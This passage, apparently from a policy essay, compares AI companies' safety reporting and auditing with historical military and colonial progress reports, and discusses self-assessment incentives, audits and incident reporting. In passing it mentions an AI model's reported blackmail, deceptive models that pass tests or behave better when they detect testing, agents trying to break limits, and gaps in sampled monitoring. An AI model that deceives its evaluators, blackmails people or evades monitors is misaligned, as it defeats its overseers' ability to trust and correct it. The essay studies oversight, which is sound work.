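| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
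| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI told the institute that its staff had used the model widely for a period before outside testing finished. No other company disclosed how its outside tests were timed relative to internal use, so OpenAI's disclosure revealed a weakness that others may share.

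The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one with good practices that publishes little about them. A company that published inaccurate reassurances could also receive too high a grade, because the reviewers could not verify them.

The institute's own views could bias the grades in the other direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute also chose the indicators and the reviewers. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models, since those customers can add their own safety controls. This objection is reasonable for some of the tests, but it does not explain why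 Mistral has not published a safety framework.

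## How far the same incentives apply to AI developers

Direct comparisons between AI developers' reports and those of armies or colonial governments are hard to find. Writers usually look to other fields for precedents. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, compare AI testing with aviation, medicine and financial auditing. *Deviant Machines* (2026) likens undisclosed AI incidents to crimes missing from police statistics, which criminologists call the "dark figure". In a short forum post, Iqbal borrows from intelligence agencies' methods for warning of an attack. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, come closest to a military comparison, but they discuss how Cold War engineers decided which nuclear risks were acceptable, not how officials reported progress.

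The agency models can provide the missing comparison, although they fit an AI company less well than an army. Congress gave the Defense Department the job of building Afghan forces and could stop paying for it. The public never hired an AI company and can restrain one only through the law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders bear most of the consequences of AI systems but have little ability to examine or contest them.

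### Reporting on one's own work

Like advisers in Afghanistan, who rated the units they were training, AI companies test the models they hope to sell. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies therefore design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should look for as many failures as possible. They infer this from incentives and from other industries, and do not measure how often it happens.

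A company has more to lose from a false report than the adviser did. He went home after a year, but the company still owns the model when it fails and may lose customers or a lawsuit.

Incentives can also favor bad news. American commanders in Iraq had a reason to call their partners unready, and an AI company can gain by stressing danger. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A commentator on the technology site Leikeji infers that Anthropic's report of blackmail by Claude Opus 4 was promotional from its release alongside the model. But companies normally publish system cards at launch, so the timing is weak evidence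 of the motive.

The incentive to report good results is therefore strongest for claims that safeguards work, because a company seldom gains by admitting that they don't.

### Choosing the measure

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which they promise to act. The Bush administration had less control over how progress in Iraq was measured in 2007, because Congress chose the 18 benchmarks.

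Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies are deciding which risks to accept, a decision that belongs to the public. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people normally accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and use a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.

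A limit like Starr's would be hard to apply to AI catastrophes, which are rare and depend on circumstances that nobody has observed. A legislature could set a number, but no one could show whether a model met it. That is a reason to use other kinds of threshold, but it doesn't follow that the companies should choose them.

A company can also choose tests that reveal little. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was secretly deceptive, but said that evidence in the system card contributed very little to this doubt. A company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

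Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that 90% of deceptive models and 95% of honest ones would pass a test. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 9.5%.

The model really did pass, but passing lowered the probability that it is bad by only half a percentage point. Readers need to know how often a bad model would have passed, and they cannot learn that from a list of good results.

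Outsiders can devise their own tests for a released model, so the company's choice of measure matters less. With unreleased models and internal safeguards, the company is in much the same position as a military headquarters that writes its own rating scale.

### Deadlines

Britain had announced a date for Iraq's independence before it reported on whether Iraq was ready. An AI company sets its own launch date and can postpone it, as OpenAI did with Astra. The pressure on the company comes mainly from rivals. Williams and Scurrell argue that competition leaves testers less time to try to make a model misbehave.

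Assessing a model just before launch may also be too late, since it can do damage while only the company is using it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. If staff already depend on the model when the results arrive, acting on a bad result means taking it away from them.

AI companies face deadline pressure with each new model, but their executives can move deadlines more easily than ministers who had promised voters a withdrawal could.

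### Bad news on the way up

Supervisors in Saigon told dissenting junior officers to "get on the team". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees of AI companies may censor themselves when outsiders check whether the company is keeping its promises. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove.

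AI companies have an advantage over armies because an investigator can go back to the original observation. A computer can record every command an AI agent gives, whereas an adviser's head count at morning parade leaves no such record.

But companies do not examine everything their agents do. According to *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two incidents it reported. If monitors check a random fifth of samples and always recognise misbehaviour, the chance of missing something that happens in *n* samples is 0.8<sup>n</sup>. That is 80% for one sample, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Such monitors would catch common misbehaviour but would probably miss something that happened only once.

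Such gaps can arise even when nobody wants to hide anything. *Deviant Machines* also reports that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. It reports that Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, at first found only a quarter of the exposed secrets it later recovered, although it had every reason to find them all. Distortion between levels is a real danger in AI companies, but failures that nobody notices may be a larger one.

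### Overseers who want good news

White House officials in 1967 wanted the public to hear that the Viet Cong were weakening, so they were poor judges of MACV's figures. The Trump administration has a similar conflict of interest over AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the president created a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", that is supposed to both ensure that America keeps its lead in AI and report on AI's risks.

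Members of the task force have also met AI companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the White House statement that followed, in which both sides repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The assessment may well be right, but an overseer who has reassured the public jointly with the companies will find it awkward to announce later that the assessment was wrong.

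Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has also kept its voluntary rules for advanced models private, and that smaller AI companies have complained. There may be security reasons for this, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model that satisfies the rules has passed a strict test or an easy one.

However, AI companies face more than one overseer. The FTC is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. State attorneys general, congressional committees and private plaintiffs are pursuing them too. These overseers have different interests, and some would gain from exposing a false claim. The desire for good news therefore compromises oversight by the White House more than oversight by the courts.

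A White House proposal to override state AI laws could reduce the number of overseers. The proposal was not yet law when AGORA collected it in July, and this description comes from AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary that no editor had reviewed.

### What outsiders can and cannot test

Rivals can buy access to a released model and have a strong reason to publicise its failings, whereas nobody could get that kind of access to an Afghan battalion and publish an independent rating. Companies have also occasionally evaluated models together.

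Customers and rivals cannot examine an AI developer's internal models or training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that even invited evaluators have mostly worked through an external connection to the model. They could see how the model answered, but not whether the company's own monitoring would catch it misbehaving.

Employees can reveal what a company is hiding, and a court can demand its records. But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a company from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry about assessors finding wrongdoing, and that the law may later force disclosure of those findings.

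A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Factory owners in Gujarat could also clean up for an auditor's visit, but they knew they were doing it. An AI company could be deceived by its own model, and an independent auditor using the same tests would make the same mistake. To address this, Iqbal suggests comparing several independent signs of a model's behaviour, as intelligence analysts do with a secretive opponent. The post does not show that this would work for AI.

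### Risk relative to competitors

A company can change how much risk it accepts without changing any test. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to the risk a model adds to that from competitors' existing models. The argument is that strict safeguards on a company's own model do little to protect the world if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

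Anthropic's policy became more permissive about loosening its own safeguards. In 2023 it mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which required it to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

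The reasoning is sound if the rival's model is as capable and less protected, and if a second risky model adds little danger. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish either condition. Companies keep some safeguards secret and struggle to measure even their own models. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections while still unsure whether the model required them.

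A second model can also add plenty of danger. More users will receive harmful medical advice if two popular models give it. A terrorist might not know about the rival's weaker model, or might combine the two. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup> = 1.99%,

nearly double the risk from one.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose ten companies relax their safeguards in turn and each raises the total risk by 2%. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by about 22%, since 1.02<sup>10</sup> is about 1.22. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not prevent this, because if the least careful company halved its protection, OpenAI could lower its own and still keep the promise.

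Humphrys made a comparable argument in 1931, when he told the Mandates Commission that Iraq's administration was imperfect but so were those of many other countries. AI companies, however, serve as one another's baseline, so each relaxation of standards can justify the next, whereas Britain's comparison did not make the other countries worse governed.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also suggest that courts might reject the argument. In their example, a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

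### Who appoints, pays and gives access

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

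AI companies now usually negotiate auditors' access through individual contracts, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for new ways to pay auditors and a body to oversee them. Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of the problem but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

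Gujarat's experiment went further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues say the profession must first grow quickly without losing quality.

#### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded assessors* work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer. The result is good evidence that access helps, although one person could examine only part of the system.

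The later investigation at OpenAI had less favourable terms. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every three months. Under their proposal, assessors would receive whatever they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. The company's right to remove material would be as narrow as in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body.

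Inspectors work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where the law gives them access. AI companies have so far admitted assessors voluntarily. Britain opposed a resident League of Nations observer in Iraq, whereas the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host more assessors. But as long as a company can end the arrangement, assessors who want to stay have a reason not to offend it. Having them report to a government would help only if that government wanted to hear bad news.

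#### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with that part of the law, so they can no longer avoid an audit for fear of the result.

The word "retain" leaves the choice of auditor with the company, as the old Gujarat rules did. The company also writes the framework, so an audit could find that the company complied without showing that the framework's standards were high enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* adds that vague promises are hard to audit, and suggests replacing optional clauses with commitments to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. A company that expects an audit may prefer to keep its promises vague.

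#### The White House accord

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

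It also does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask for an audit so narrow that it misses the main risks. The omission is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications for assessors.

At their meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to aim for a board committee to meet by the January date. These are output measures, and a company could meet every one without making its models any safer. The auditor may also start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against.

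The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies under audit will help decide what the audits require. Crowell & Moring warns that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The accord may still be useful. It publicly commits the companies to outside audits, and Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes many of the same principles. But a company that breaks the accord mainly risks embarrassment, unless it also makes a false public claim that the FTC can pursue.

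### Asking what was learned

Auditors can find a failure only if someone has recorded it. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Deviant Machines* argues that regulators also need to count the incidents that companies contained. Otherwise they cannot tell whether ten reported failures came from twenty attempts by AI agents to break their limits or from twenty thousand.

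*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that people are more willing to report when they share an interest in preventing the harm, or when the law protects those who come forward. It suggests that a system could require developers to report and invite users to do so voluntarily. Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but if it is too broad, a company could escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting it promptly.

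Young faced the same trade-off in foreign aid. He proposed that overseers ask agencies "What have you learned?" before asking about their progress. Legislators would examine how an agency collects evidence, what the evidence shows about its goals, and what it plans to change. Young thinks legislators would still find out about progress, but officials would have less reason to exaggerate it. Officials could admit a failure if they could also show what they were doing differently.

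One objection is that this weakens accountability. An agency could spend years learning without achieving anything, and Young would let officials answer for a failure by showing that they had followed the available evidence. He replies that officials would be allowed to make mistakes but would still be accountable for repeating them, asking the wrong questions, collecting poor data or ignoring the findings.

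This answer is only partly convincing. Officials can exaggerate what they have learned as easily as what they have achieved, and they would report more lessons if promotion came to depend on them. Young concedes that the incentive to distort would persist at first. The overseer still needs an independent measurement of whether anything has improved.

Young does not discuss AI, and applying his proposal there raises a further difficulty. An aid agency can often try again after a failed project, but an AI company's mistake may harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and some harms cannot be undone. A regulator may therefore have to forbid certain mistakes outright, no matter how much the company would learn from them.

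His question is useful for failures that have already happened, if someone checks the answer. A legislator could ask OpenAI what it had learned from the attack on Hugging Face. If the company replied that its monitors would now detect an unauthorised message board, an outside assessor could set one up and see whether the monitors detected it.
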